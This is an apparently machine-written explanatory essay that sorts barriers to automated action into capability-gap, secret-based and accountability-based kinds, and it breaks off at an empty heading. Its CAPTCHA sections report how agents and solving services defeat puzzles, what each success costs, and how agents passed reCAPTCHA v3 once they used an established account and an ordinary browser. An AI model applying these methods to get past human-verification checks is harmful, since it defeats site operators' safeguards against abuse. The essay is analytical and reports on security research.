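# Capability-Gap, Secret-Based and Accountability-Based Barriers to Automated Action

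## What stops a program from acting: three kinds of barrier

A barrier to automated action is a step in an ordinary transaction that an actor must get past before the action takes effect, and that software has trouble getting past without a person's help. Examples are the distorted letters on a sign-up page, the code a bank texts to a customer's phone and the signature at the foot of a contract. The gatekeeper is the website, bank, agency, court or employer that sets the step. Friction is the money, time, effort or risk that the step adds to the action.

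Many of these steps existed before any software could attempt them. They matter more now because of agents, AI systems that act through software by clicking, typing and calling services. Once an agent can attempt most of what a person does at a keyboard, it is useful to know why a particular step stops it and whether better software would remove that barrier.

Some barriers work only while machines are worse than people at a task. Others require a secret that the software does not have, and a third kind requires a person whom a court can hold responsible. This division combines ideas that legal scholars and computer scientists have described separately since at least the 1990s, though no single work seems to set out all three.

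### A loan application, step by step

Suppose someone in the United States applies for a mortgage on a lender's website. Before the applicant can open an account, the site may show a CAPTCHA, an automatic test meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. The applicant then fills in a long form. The standard form for American home loans is the *Uniform Residential Loan Application* from Fannie Mae, a government-backed company that buys mortgages from lenders. It begins with the borrower's name, any alternate names, employment and other income. Fannie Mae's instructions describe further sections on property, debts, the purpose of the loan and military service.

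The puzzle and the form are both capability-gap barriers, which work only while machines do the required task worse than people, or at higher cost. The lender added the puzzle to keep programs out. It uses the form to collect information, but the tedium of filling it in also deters anyone who wants to file five hundred applications in an afternoon.

The site sends a code to the applicant's phone and requires the applicant to enter it. This is a secret-based barrier, which an actor passes by showing that it has information or a device that others lack. A password is the simplest example. Stronger versions use a mathematically linked pair of keys. The private key signs a message, and the public key lets others check the signature. A hardware token stores a private key and signs messages without revealing the key.

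Near the end, the mortgage application asks for declarations about the property, its financing and the applicant's financial past, and includes a section on the applicant's legal obligations. Ticking these boxes takes no skill and reveals no secret, but a false answer may be punished. An FBI notice on mortgage fraud gives the maximum penalty as 30 years in federal prison, a $1,000,000 fine, or both. Such a step is an accountability-based barrier. An actor gets past it only when an identifiable person or organisation accepts legal responsibility for the act. This responsibility brings liability, a legal duty to pay or to undergo punishment when an act causes harm or breaks a rule.

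### The sorting test

These steps differ in what a program of unlimited skill would still lack. It would have everything it needed to solve the puzzle and fill in the form. It would still need to be given the code, because it couldn't work out by reading or reasoning which six digits arrived on a stranger's phone. For the declarations, it would need a person whom a court could force to pay.

The test works only if "skill" has limits. It covers any task that a person can do, however well and cheaply it is done. It does not cover unlimited computing power, because a program that could try every possible key would eventually find the right one. Mathematical talent is harder to classify. If a clever enough mathematician could work out private keys from public ones, a key would be a very hard puzzle rather than a secret. Counting keys as secrets therefore assumes that no such shortcut exists.

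The test also doesn't depend on how a step looks. A bank that asks for a customer's mother's maiden name appears to have a secret-based barrier, but a program that is good at searching public records may find the answer. The loan form looks like mere typing, but it presents a small secret-based barrier to an impostor, who must obtain the applicant's payslips or invent the figures. An agent working for the applicant already has the payslips. Any program can type a name into the signature box. If the applicant told it to, the applicant is responsible for the contents. If nobody of that name agreed, the result is a forgery, and investigators look for whoever ran the program. Many real steps mix the kinds of barrier like this, and a few may fit none of them.

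### When an attempt pays

Few barriers stop everyone. Mostly they change the arithmetic for people who run programs, and a simple rule captures a good deal of it. Let p be the chance that an automated attempt gets past the barrier, v the value of getting past it, and c the cost of one try. On average the attempt pays when

p × v > c.

Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues, in *Re: CAPTCHAs* (2010), applied this kind of reasoning to the puzzles that spammers had to get past to open free e-mail accounts. Businesses that employed human solvers charged as little as $1 per thousand puzzles, so c was a tenth of a cent. An earlier study had estimated the revenue from one spam message for pharmaceuticals at about $0.00001, so an account covered the cost of solving its puzzle after about 100 messages. If the mail provider closes the account after 50, the spammer loses money, even though the puzzle is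 no harder. Motoyama and colleagues warned against relying on the exact figure, because the revenue estimate came from a single study of spam sent by a different route, but the method of calculation does not depend on it.

A small p offers little protection when tries cost almost nothing. If a try costs a hundredth of a cent and success is worth $5, the attempt pays at any success rate above one in 50,000. Errors by language models, the text-trained systems inside most agents, may not deter attackers either. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) points out that if 10% of attempted attacks fail because the model imagined a weakness that was not there, the attacker loses only about 10% of the proceeds and carries on. *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines* (2025) uses a game-theoretic model to show that pushing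 the success rate towards zero does not by itself end the attacks while tries cost almost nothing. It recommends penalties that fall on attackers whether or not they succeed.

Such penalties count toward c, which includes more than the money spent on each attempt. Motoyama and colleagues report that many forums blocked an internet address after five to seven failed attempts, so even a free guess, if wrong, brought the address closer to being blocked. Legal punishment also counts toward c. In *Structural Rights in Privacy*, the legal scholar Harry Surden (2007) uses the economist Gary Becker's formula, in which the expected cost of breaking a law is the probability of detection and conviction multiplied by the penalty.

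The three kinds of barrier affect p and c differently. A capability-gap barrier keeps p low or c high for as long as machines find the task hard. A secret-based barrier keeps p tiny. A blind guess at a six-digit code has a one-in-a-million chance of success, however capable the guesser, and a gatekeeper that locks the account after a few wrong guesses prevents the guesser from trying the remaining codes. An accountability-based barrier hardly changes p, since anyone can sign, but it raises c by adding the risk of punishment.

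The rule so far leaves out the set-up cost. Carlini and colleagues include it in their formula, where the value of an attack is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the weakness and building the attack. In the notation above, with n tries and a set-up cost F, the campaign pays when n × (p × v − c) > F. A program with 10,000 users is cheaper to attack than one with 10,000,000, but not a thousand times cheaper. Carlini and colleagues argue that this is why criminals have concentrated on popular software.

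The effort of setting up a solving service also explains how a barrier can fail against mass use and still stop a single careless attempt. A spammer who wants a million accounts will research solving services, pay a deposit, connect the service to a script and accept some failures. For somebody who has told an agent to open one account, the solution costs only a tenth of a cent, but arranging to buy it may take longer than opening the account by hand, and a single failure ends the task. Butler Lampson, in *Computer Security in the Real World*, an essay from the early 2000s, similarly wrote that ordinary locks keep out casual intruders by raising the threshold for a break-in, and that nobody expects more of them.

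The opposite failure is also possible. Anyone with a free day could always go to a courthouse and read one stranger's file, but nobody could read ten thousand.

Language models change the cost of automated action as well as its chance of success. Carlini and colleagues searched half a million e-mails from the energy company Enron for passwords. A conventional scanning tool found slightly more than 300 for $1.50, and just under 70% of its hits were genuine. A language model found over 600, and more than 95% of its hits were genuine, but the cheapest suitable models cost $60 to $100 to run on the same e-mails. At those prices, using a language model was worthwhile only if each extra password was worth more than about 40 cents. But prices were already falling fast. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, was more precise than the original GPT-4 at a hundredth of the cost.

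### Where the distinction comes from

The idea that things other than law constrain people is familiar in legal writing. Lessig (1999), in *The Law of the Horse*, named four regulators of conduct: law, markets, social norms and architecture. By architecture he meant the physical world as people find it and, online, software and hardware, including passwords and encryption. He also noted that courts punish people after they act, while a price or a brick wall constrains them when they try to act.

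Lessig's example about children and pornography also applies to automation. A shopkeeper can usually see that a customer is a child, but a website can't, because requests look alike whoever sends them. A website also can't see whether a customer is human, which nobody had to prove at a bank counter. CAPTCHAs are an attempt to replace that missing evidence.

Lampson wrote that real-world security is about value, locks and punishment, and that it depends more on police than on locks, because perfect locks cost too much and the prospect of prison makes burglary unattractive. Locks correspond roughly to secret-based barriers, and punishment to accountability-based ones. His scheme has no equivalent of a capability gap, where the burglar is merely too slow or too clumsy to do the task.

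Surden distinguishes explicit structural constraints from latent ones. Explicit constraints, such as fences and encryption, are built to block conduct. Latent constraints are the effort and expense that arise from the state of technology, and they regulate conduct without anyone deciding that they should. His clearest example is paper court files. These could contain Social Security numbers and financial details, and the public could read them, but most people did not look because it meant traveling to the records office, making requests to a clerk and searching thousands of pages. When searchable files went online, this protection disappeared even though no legislature had repealed anything.

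Surden argued that because a latent constraint consists only of cost, it can vanish abruptly when a technology lowers that cost, and that lawmakers often discover only afterwards that they had been relying on it. To anticipate such losses, he proposed identifying which cost an emerging technology reduces, then looking for conduct that only this cost was preventing. One of his examples was unauthorised DNA sequencing, which was too expensive in 2007 to need a law but has since become cheap.

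The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz applied a similar argument to AI in *Levels of Friction* (2025). His scale runs from level 0, for things that happen by default, to level 6, for the physically impossible. Level 1 is legal and easy, level 2 is available but annoying, and levels 3 to 5 carry increasing legal risk. In his account, current AI moves many tasks from level 2 to level 1 or below. He thinks that less friction is usually better, but that other arrangements depend on some of it. For example, a shop can offer a generous returns policy because returning things is a nuisance, a handwritten note means something because it took time, and the effort of applying for a job keeps the number of applications low enough to read.

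Mowshowitz's main illustration is American sports betting, where participation rose sharply after the barrier dropped from level 2 to level 1. This example doesn't measure the effects of AI. He also usefully amends Surden's picture of sudden loss by observing that people often adjust to a lower barrier slowly at first and then quickly. A difficulty may therefore be gone well before people change their behavior.

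Levels measure how much friction a step involves, and Lessig's regulators identify where it comes from. Neither explains why better models would make one annoying step easy but leave another unchanged. The table below sorts the steps of the loan application by Lessig's regulators, Surden's constraints and the test of unlimited skill.

| Step | Regulator | Constraint | What a perfectly skilled program still lacks |
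|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle at sign-up | Architecture | Structural, explicit | Nothing |
| Labour of the long form | Architecture | Structural, latent | Nothing |
| Code sent to a phone | Architecture | Structural, explicit | The code |
| Declarations under penalty | Law | Legal | A person to hold liable |

Both older schemes group the puzzle with the phone code, because somebody built each of them to keep others out. The last column groups the puzzle with the tedious form instead, and applying Surden's method to that grouping gives a prediction. AI makes competent attention cheaper, and the puzzle and the form require little else. Better models should therefore cause erosion, meaning that it becomes cheaper or easier to get software past them, whether or not a gatekeeper designed them as barriers. Greater skill does not reveal the code or provide a defendant, so whoever runs the program still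 has to get the code from somebody who holds it and find somebody willing to sign.

The prediction covers only direct attacks on a secret. A model that writes a convincing message in a bank's name makes it easier to trick a customer into revealing a code, so a more skilled program can still get a secret through its owner. Lampson described a cruder version of this when he remarked that the easiest way to break into a system is very often to bribe an insider.

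## Puzzles that only people could solve

The sign-up puzzle is the clearest capability-gap barrier, because the people who named it put the gap into its definition. In *CAPTCHA*, von Ahn, Blum and colleagues (2003) added the condition that anyone with a program that reliably passes the test must be able to use it to solve an open problem in artificial intelligence. They modelled this on cryptography, where researchers show that anyone who breaks a particular cipher could also factor large numbers.

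Von Ahn and colleagues called it a win-win situation to base a test on an unsolved AI problem. If the problem stays unsolved, websites can use the test to tell people from programs. If somebody solves it, the websites lose their test, but AI has advanced and the solution has other uses, such as hidden communication.

The comparison with cryptography is weaker than it looks. "Unsolved" meant only that nobody had written the program yet, and many companies wanted programs that could read and see for reasons unrelated to spam. The puzzle also has to stay easy for people. A cryptographer worried about faster computers can choose a longer key without customers noticing, but a website that makes its letters twice as hard to read will lose customers.

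The idea predates the definition. Lecture slides from the University of San Francisco trace it to an unpublished 1997 manuscript by the cryptographer Moni Naor and to a 1998 patent by the search engine AltaVista, which used slightly distorted pictures of text to deter bots. Text-recognition software later broke AltaVista's version.

### One challenge from start to finish

A challenge might show a grid of nine photographs with an instruction to click every square containing a traffic light. *COGNITION* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes such a challenge as images X, an instruction q and a correct answer y. The challenge runs in five steps.

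1. Issue. The server chooses or generates a puzzle, sends X and q to the browser, and keeps y to itself.
2. Perceive. The solver finds the puzzle on the page, reads the instruction and works out which squares show traffic lights.
3. Act. The solver turns that judgement into clicks at particular points on the screen. Other puzzles require dragging, typing or holding a button down.
4. Submit. The solver presses the button that sends the answer, unless the page sends it automatically.
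5. Score. The server compares the answer with y and returns a pass or a fail. Some servers also check how the pointer moved and how long everything took.

A program can fail at any step after the first, and its overall score doesn't show which one. *CaptchaArena* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 4,000 puzzles of 20 types, and the model solved 11.4%. It averaged 56.6% on the four types where the page submits the answer automatically. It scored 0.5% or less on each of the other 16, mainly because it didn't press the submit button.

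Sites usually allow another try after a failure. If a program solves a share p of puzzles and the tries are independent, its chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

With three tries, a program that solves 40% of puzzles gets through 78% of the time, and one that solves 60% gets through 94%.

### How the earlier puzzles fell

Attackers could defeat distorted text from the start. A program by the computer scientists Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik broke one visual CAPTCHA in 2003, the same year CAPTCHAs were formally defined (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026, *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs*). Neural networks later broke text puzzles reliably, and *Broken Gates* (Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues, 2026) cites attacks with success rates above 94%.

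Websites then switched to photo puzzles, which seemed to require a human understanding of ordinary scenes. *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era* (Salman and Bicakci, 2026) lists the attacks that followed. In 2016 Suphannee Sivakorn and colleagues solved 71% of the image challenges in Google's reCAPTCHA and 83.5% of Facebook's. In 2020 another team reached 83% on reCAPTCHA, taking about 20 seconds per puzzle. By 2024 Andreas Plesner and colleagues had come close to a perfect score on reCAPTCHA's picture-sorting puzzles, using an object detector they had trained on 14,000 images. The detector couldn't recognize kinds of objects that it hadn't been trained on.

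The next puzzles required simple reasoning, such as rotating an object until it matches another. They stopped image detectors but not language models that can also process images. By early 2026, according to Liu and colleagues, leading models solved 80% to 90% of "Bingo" puzzles, in which the solver swaps two cells to complete a row. The best model solved 100% of the puzzles that require picking out an animal.

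Google had meanwhile tried replacing the puzzle with reCAPTCHA v3, which watches visitors in the background and gives each a score. Ousat and colleagues cite two attacks on it. A 2019 program learned mouse movements that earned a passing score 97.4% of the time, though in a simplified grid version of the task. A 2022 program trained for months against the real scoring system and passed up to 99.6% of the time.

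The win-win prediction, that breaking these puzzles would advance AI, came true only loosely. Programs did become able to solve the puzzles as AI advanced, but much of that progress came earlier, from work on other problems. The 2020 attack used a general object detector, and recent attackers mostly pay to use a commercial model.

### What recent agents can solve

*Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) contains 225 puzzles of 20 types, including jigsaws, sliders, dice to add up and icons to click in order. Agents had to solve them in a live browser. People got 93.3% right, while the best agent, which ran OpenAI's o3 model, got 40%. The agents met each type once, and nearly all their scores are multiples of five, so one lucky puzzle may have raised a score by about five percentage points.

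Later models did better on the same kinds of puzzle. Wang and colleagues gave models the pictures from 18 of the 20 types directly and accepted typed answers instead of clicks. GPT-5 solved 60.7% when given carefully worded instructions. In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues published a rebuilt version of all 20 types that required real clicks and drags. People scored 94.1%, and three commercial models scored between 49.4% and 69.2%. Zhang and colleagues then trained the small model that had failed to click the submit button, which raised its score from 11.4% to 71.7%, above all three commercial models.

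Liu and colleagues, several of whom had worked on *Open CaptchaWorld*, designed 27 new types of puzzle because machines could solve the older ones. The new puzzles involve shadows, mirrors, holes to count and shapes that appear only when they move. People solved 98.8% of them. The best agent, GPT-5.2 on its highest reasoning setting, solved 5.9%, or 8 of the 135 it attempted. Longer reasoning helped a little. Gemini 3 Flash, a cheaper Google model, went from 0.6% on its lowest setting to 3.2% on its highest. Agents often looked at the right part of the screen but did the wrong thing there, such as pressing "submit" on a jigsaw without dragging a piece.

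*HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) used one set of puzzles and varied the conditions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90% on clean pages, 79.2% on pages with distracting or deceptive content, and 62% on harder variants. Its score fell to 23.8% when the server also checked the trace of the agent's actions. These averages cover different groups of puzzles (ten, ten, five and eight types, respectively), so they exaggerate some differences and understate others. Claude had scored about 98% on the ordinary versions of the five types with hard variants, and 88% on the eight types with trace checks when those checks were absent. On slider puzzles alone, it scored 98% on a clean page, 65% in the hard variant and 10% with the trace check.

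These results are already out of date. In *Correct Answers, Closed Gates*, Song, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested models in October on nine puzzle types from the same benchmark, with trace checks, deceptive pages and the hard setting wherever one existed. GPT-5.5 solved 80%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 76.7% and Claude Opus 4.8 75.6%, compared with a best trace-checked score of 45% in the original *HLL* tests. Newer models have come out since, and GPT-5.2, which did best on Liu and colleagues' puzzles, is now several versions old.

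### Why the scores disagree

Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of puzzles. Liu and colleagues kept a new type only if Gemini 3 Flash solved under 30% of a small pilot set and people solved over 90%, so that model's low scores were partly a result of the selection. Other models, which weren't used in the selection, did about as badly, which suggests that the weakness was general among models of that time. Still, puzzles chosen because a machine fails them can't show how machines do on puzzles in general. An average over types also gives a rare puzzle as much weight as a common one. In *MirrorCAPTCHA*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to correct for this by weighting 18 types by how often a visitor would meet them, using a sample of 2,095 real websites. A small model they trained for the purpose beat Gemini 2.5 Pro by 9.4 points.

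Agents also often fail because they are imprecise. Teoh, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Are CAPTCHAs Still Bot-hard?*, built Halligan, which solved 60.7% of 2,600 puzzles across 26 types. More than a quarter of its failures were near misses, such as one wrong letter, a slider a few pixels off or a count off by one. Wang and colleagues similarly found that GPT-5 sometimes described the right spot in its written reasoning but then gave coordinates outside it. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CaptchaAgent*, still list exact counting, continuous geometry and steps in a fixed order as the main difficulties. A gatekeeper can therefore lower every agent's score by narrowing the margin of error, without requiring any new kind of understanding.

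Trace checks measure how a solver acts rather than what it answers. In the October tests, Song and colleagues compared their own software with MobileAgent, an existing framework for running agents, on 90 puzzles. Using MobileAgent, GPT-5.5 answered 13 puzzles correctly but still failed them because the server rejected the way it had acted.

The software around a model can matter as much as the model. GPT-5.5 scored 80% with software that Song and colleagues designed for these puzzles, and between 26.7% and 66.7% with three other frameworks. But even with the new software, the older Claude Opus 4.6 scored only 34.4%, less than half of Opus 4.8's score.

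Speed can also decide the result. In *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs*, three employees of Roundtable, a company that sells human verification, tested agents on Google's CAPTCHA demonstration page. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 60% of trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 56% and GPT-5 in 28%. GPT-5 reasoned for so long, and reversed its own clicks so often, that challenges kept expiring.

In all these tests, an agent's failure doesn't show that machines can't do the task. Two researchers at Bern University of Applied Sciences, in *Breaking Darknet CAPTCHAs with general purpose LLM* (2026), tried three puzzles from sites on the dark web. In one of them, the solver turns the middle of a picture until it matches the ring around it. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *An AI CAPTCHA solver talked itself out of the right answer* that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved seven of ten, taking 67 seconds each. A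 short script using circle-detection mathematics from the 1970s solved all ten in 0.006 seconds each. When the researchers let Gemini call the script, it rejected some of the script's correct answers and its score fell by a fifth. GPT-4o solved only one in ten, so a test using that model alone would have made the puzzle look fairly secure.

### What one solved puzzle costs

On their project page, Liu and colleagues put GPT-5.2's bill at $6.02 per puzzle. With a success rate of 5.9%, the average cost of one success is

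$6.02 ÷ 0.059 ≈ $102.

An attempt is then profitable only if getting through is worth more than $102, by the rule p × v > c, and few free accounts are worth that much.

The real cost per puzzle may be higher than $6.02. That figure equals the total bill of about $3,122 divided by all 519 puzzles in the set, but GPT-5.2 attempted only 135. If the whole bill was for those 135, each attempt cost about $23 and each success about $390.

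Neither figure is a good measure of the barrier, though, because an attacker has no reason to choose the most expensive model. Gemini 3 Flash solved 3.2% of the 519 puzzles for a total of $6.50, or 39 cents per success. These figures, from Liu and colleagues' own table, don't support their description of attacks on the puzzles as "financially ruinous" whatever the computing budget. The model did fail about 30 times for every success, and a site that limits attempts could notice those failures.

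Older puzzles are cheaper to solve. Wang and colleagues estimate that GPT-5 solves the types it is good at for less than 10 cents per success. They estimate that six hard types, including counting dice and clicking an exact spot, cost ten to a hundred times as much. Salman and Bicakci report that Halligan, which runs on GPT-4o, costs $2.40 per hundred solutions.

Solving services make all of these puzzles less effective. Ousat and colleagues collected the prices of seven, which ranged from $0.10 to $5.00 per thousand puzzles. These services used to rely on human workers, and many now combine workers with software. Wang and colleagues, drawing on older measurements, put the cost of human solving at 0.5 to 2 cents per puzzle.

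| Solver | Puzzles | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 agent | Next-Gen | $102, possibly $390 |
| Gemini 3 Flash agent | Next-Gen | $0.39 |
| GPT-5 | Easier Open CaptchaWorld types | Under $0.10 |
| Halligan | 26 commercial types | $0.024 |
| Solving services | Types in wide use | $0.0001 to $0.005 |

Even at the highest price the services quote, $102 would buy about 20,000 solutions. These prices are for puzzles that many sites already use, so a new type might cost more at first. But people take an average of 31 seconds to solve one of Liu and colleagues' puzzles, so a worker earning $2 an hour could solve one for less than two cents. Paying a person is therefore still the cheapest way to get past a puzzle that no agent can solve.

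The 2026 prices also lie on either side of the $1 per thousand that Motoyama and colleagues found in 2010. For a spammer who buys in bulk, the price of solving a puzzle has changed little in sixteen years of AI progress, because human labour had already made it very low. The change is larger for someone who wants one account and has an agent that can solve the puzzle itself, because they no longer need a contract with a solving service, which removes most of the set-up.

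hCaptcha (2026), which sells CAPTCHAs, defends them on the same economic grounds, arguing that they remain effective partly because they raise attackers' costs and slow attacks down. That is plausible where each success is worth a fraction of a cent, as with some spam, but much less plausible for a concert ticket or a bank login. Ousat and colleagues included hCaptcha's easy and hard settings in their tests and found that the solving services got past puzzle-based defences 100% of the time.

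### Replacing a broken puzzle

A gatekeeper whose puzzle no longer works can look for another task that people still do better. Liu and colleagues started with tasks that models reportedly do poorly, such as following motion across several frames or keeping a running count, and turned each into a puzzle with a fixed rule. For 25 of their 27 puzzle types, scripts generate fresh examples along with the answers, so nobody has to label pictures by hand and an attacker gains little by memorising old examples. *Invisible in Space, Visible in Time* (2026) targets a similar weakness with a CAPTCHA that relies on motion to stop agents that operate a screen.

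How long a replacement puzzle lasts depends on how much of it is new. Changing only the pictures doesn't seem to work for long. Salman and Bicakci built a solver for image grids from a fast detector and a slower vision-language model. In their simulation, the website's operator altered the images to fool the detector, whose accuracy fell from 83% to 0%. The slower model still read most of the altered images, and its answers became training data for the detector, which recovered to 65%. Over a simulated year with new alterations every month, the solver recovered each time, even when the slower model was right only about 70% of the time. However, the simulated operator could only alter the images and never switched to a different kind of puzzle.

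New kinds of puzzle stay hard for machines longer. In May 2025 the best agent solved 40% of *Open CaptchaWorld*, and in September 2026 the best commercial model solved 69.2% of Zhang and colleagues' version, still about 25 points below people. The two tests differ in their pictures and controls, so comparing them gives only a rough measure of how fast machines improved. Scores rose faster on the trace-checked puzzles from *HLL*, where the best went from 45% to 80% in about four months, helped by software written for the purpose.

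Automatic generation also helps both gatekeepers and those trying to get past them. Zhang and colleagues produced 50,000 puzzles with known answers, and the first round of training, on 12,000 of them, accounted for nearly all of the small model's improvement. Anyone who can imitate a gatekeeper's generator can also produce practice puzzles. A puzzle type that no agent has seen may therefore be hard partly because it is unfamiliar, and that part of the difficulty disappears once the type is common enough to be worth training on.

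Each replacement puzzle also takes time from the people it is supposed to let in, and some of them fail it. At 31 seconds per puzzle, a million sign-ups take about 8,600 hours of human time. About 12,000 of those people fail on the first try if the human success rate is 98.8%, and about 67,000 fail if it is the 93.3% that Luo and colleagues measured. Puzzles tend to get slower for people over time, because the tasks that machines find easy are dropped first and these are often the quick ones. Ousat and colleagues report that losing visitors at the challenge step is a main reason companies have moved away from visible puzzles.

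CAPTCHAs exclude some people. Liu and colleagues acknowledge in their impact statement that CAPTCHAs may disproportionately burden users with disabilities, and they leave alternative formats to future work. All 27 of their puzzle types depend on sight. Someone who can't see the screen can't judge the direction of a shadow, and someone with a tremor may know where a jigsaw piece belongs but fail to drop it there. The usual remedy for blind visitors is an audio version, but Ousat and colleagues cite an attack that got past audio puzzles with off-the-shelf speech recognition. If a site offers both versions, a program can choose whichever is easier.

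### Scoring the visitor instead of the answer

Background scoring avoids most of this burden and has become the most common defence. Ousat and colleagues examined the landing pages of about 350,000 popular websites and found one of four major bot-detection services on 35,786 of them. Two-thirds of those sites used reCAPTCHA v3, which presents no task. It scores each session between 0 and 1, using signals from the browser and the visitor's behaviour, and the site's operator decides what to do with low scores. The default threshold is 0.5.

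The solving services that got past every puzzle succeeded only 23% of the time on average against reCAPTCHA v3, which had no puzzle to solve. Ousat and colleagues then varied the browser that their agents used. Agents that reCAPTCHA had rejected passed when they used an established Google account in an ordinary copy of Chrome with its stored history, although nobody had retrained the models. Turnstile, a rival product from Cloudflare, reacted more to how software controlled the browser. In both cases, the result depended on whether the visitor looked like a typical customer.

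The trace checks in *HLL* test whether an agent behaves like a person, so an agent can fail them by performing better than a person would. In puzzles that involve clicking a series of icons, one check rejects clicks whose positions relative to the centres of their targets are too consistent. An agent that hits the exact middle every time therefore fails. Song and colleagues wrote these rules for a benchmark, so they are simpler than those in commercial detectors, but they work on the same principle.

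Behaviour scoring is therefore only partly a capability-gap barrier. It looks for humanlike mouse movement, which the attacks of 2019 and 2022 suggest programs can learn. It also looks for years of ordinary account use, which even a perfectly capable program would lack on its first day, but a much weaker one could have if its owner lent it an account. Better models should make the mouse-movement test less effective but have little effect on the account-history test.

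Companies that sell detection disagree about how well the existing scores work. Roundtable argues in *Proof of Human. Creating the Invisible Turing Test for the Internet* that reCAPTCHA v3 fails to detect AI agents that use real browsers, but that a better detector could recognise them by their behaviour. Roundtable sells such a detector. The first claim fits what Ousat and colleagues found once they had supplied a suitable browser and account. The second depends on agents continuing to move and type differently from people, and their developers could train that difference away.

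Scoring by resemblance can also count against people who don't resemble the average customer. A new account, a browser that blocks tracking or an unusual way of using the keyboard may look suspicious. The dark-web sites in the Bern study can't collect such signals. Their visitors switch off JavaScript, the code that runs inside web pages, because other sites use it to track them. These sites therefore rely on the puzzle alone, which a laptop can solve about 160 times a second.

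## Forms and paperwork that ration by effort

Job applications, grant proposals and lawsuits exist to give employers, funders and courts information they need, not to tell people from programs. But until recently they took hours to write, which limited how many people submitted them and how often. The same is true of complaints to companies, public comments on proposed regulations and reports of software bugs. All of these are capability-gap barriers, and language models weaken them for the same reason they weaken puzzles. A website usually notices when its puzzle stops working, but an employer may never have thought of the cover letter as a defence and may notice only that more applications are arriving.

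### How effort sorts applicants

Economists call a burden of this kind an ordeal. Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, used the word for a pure waste that people must bear to qualify for a benefit. A fee is not pure waste, because somebody collects the money. Eyal and Herlitz give long waits, travel and form-filling as examples of ordeals in health care.

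Nichols and Zeckhauser argued that the waste can be worthwhile. Suppose one person would gain 100 units of well-being from a welfare payment and another only 10. A procedure that takes 11 units from anyone who completes it deters the second person and still leaves the first 89 units better off. The agency doesn't have to find out who needs the money more. This is the rule p × v > c applied to honest people, who differ in how much they value the result.

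Suppose 100 people would each gain 100 units from a grant and another 900 would each gain 10. An agency has 100 grants and can't tell the two groups apart. If applying takes effort worth 11 units, only the first group applies, and everyone in it gets a grant. They gain 10,000 units and their effort totals 1,100, for a net benefit of 8,900.

Now suppose software reduces the effort per application to 0.1 units. All 1,000 people apply, the agency draws lots, and on average only ten grants go to the people who gain most. The net benefit falls to 1,800, even though applicants' total effort falls by 1,000 units.

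The agency could read the applications instead. Suppose reading each one costs it 2 units, and it mistakenly gives ten grants to the wrong group. People in that group then have a 1.1% chance of gaining 10 units, for an expected gain of 0.11 units. This is still slightly more than the 0.1 units it costs to apply, so they keep applying.

| Cost of applying | How the agency chooses | Applications | Grants to those who gain most | Net benefit |
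|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Everyone who applies | 100 | 100 | 8,900 |
| 0.1 | By lot | 1,000 | 10 | 1,800 |
| 0.1 | Reading, at 2 each | 1,000 | 90 | 7,000 |
| 0.1 | Reading, at 0.1 each | 1,000 | 90 | 8,900 |

Having the agency read the applications recovers most of the loss, but it moves the work from the applicants to the agency. If reading comes to take as little effort as writing, the net benefit returns to its original level.

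Making an application process harder does not always select people better. The blog Roving Bandit (2012) discussed a field experiment in Indonesia in which making households apply for aid improved the selection of recipients. A commenter pointed out that a longer journey to the testing centre reduced applications without further improving the selection.

### Cover letters on a freelancing platform

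An employer can also learn about an applicant from how well they write. If good workers find it easier to write a letter tailored to the job, they are more likely to write one, and the letter becomes what economists call a signal of ability. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) measured how language models affected that signal on Freelancer.com, a website where businesses hire people for short jobs.

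The study covers about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, posted between January 2021 and July 2024, and the 2.7 million applications workers sent for them. Each application contained a price and a short letter. ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 divides the sample in two. The website added its own letter-writing tool in April 2023.

Galdin and Silbert had a language model score each letter from 0 to 18, using nine questions such as whether the applicant had evidently read the job post. Questions about tailoring counted double, and a letter that nearly duplicated another by the same worker got no credit for tailoring. They measured effort by the time between opening the post and applying. Before ChatGPT this averaged about a minute and a half, so even a very small ordeal was informative.

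In that earlier period, a letter one standard deviation better than average helped an applicant as much as cutting their price by about $26, when the average price was $149. Workers who spent longer on their letters tailored them better. Among workers who were hired, those with better letters were also more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating.

By the spring and summer of 2024, the same advantage was worth about $15. The average letter score had risen from 5.2 to 7.5, and letters from the website's own tool averaged 11.9. Among workers who used the tool, those who spent more time tended to submit lower-scoring letters. The score no longer predicted a five-star result, although this comparison rests on only 1,659 hired workers, against 8,185 before. Time spent still predicted success almost as well as it had before ChatGPT, but employers could no longer see that effort in the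 letter.

Galdin and Silbert then built a model of the earlier market and removed the letters. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth for ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Wages fell by 5%, but the total benefit to workers and employers fell by only 1%, partly because workers no longer spent time writing letters. Good workers bore most of the loss, since they tended to charge more and could no longer use a letter to justify the price.

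The simulation assumes that letters give employers no information, but in the real data they still gave some. The market also kept working after ChatGPT, with the share of posts that led to a hire at 97% of its earlier level and the completion rate at 99% of its earlier level. The model predicts that employers will fail to hire the best available person, and neither figure measures that harm.

Better cover letters don't necessarily help applicants. *Labor market signals* (2026) reports that language models improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but didn't get the applicants more interviews. The improvements were mostly in standard passages that had little influence on recruiters. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using language models put more value on good letters written by people.

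### More applications, more lawsuits

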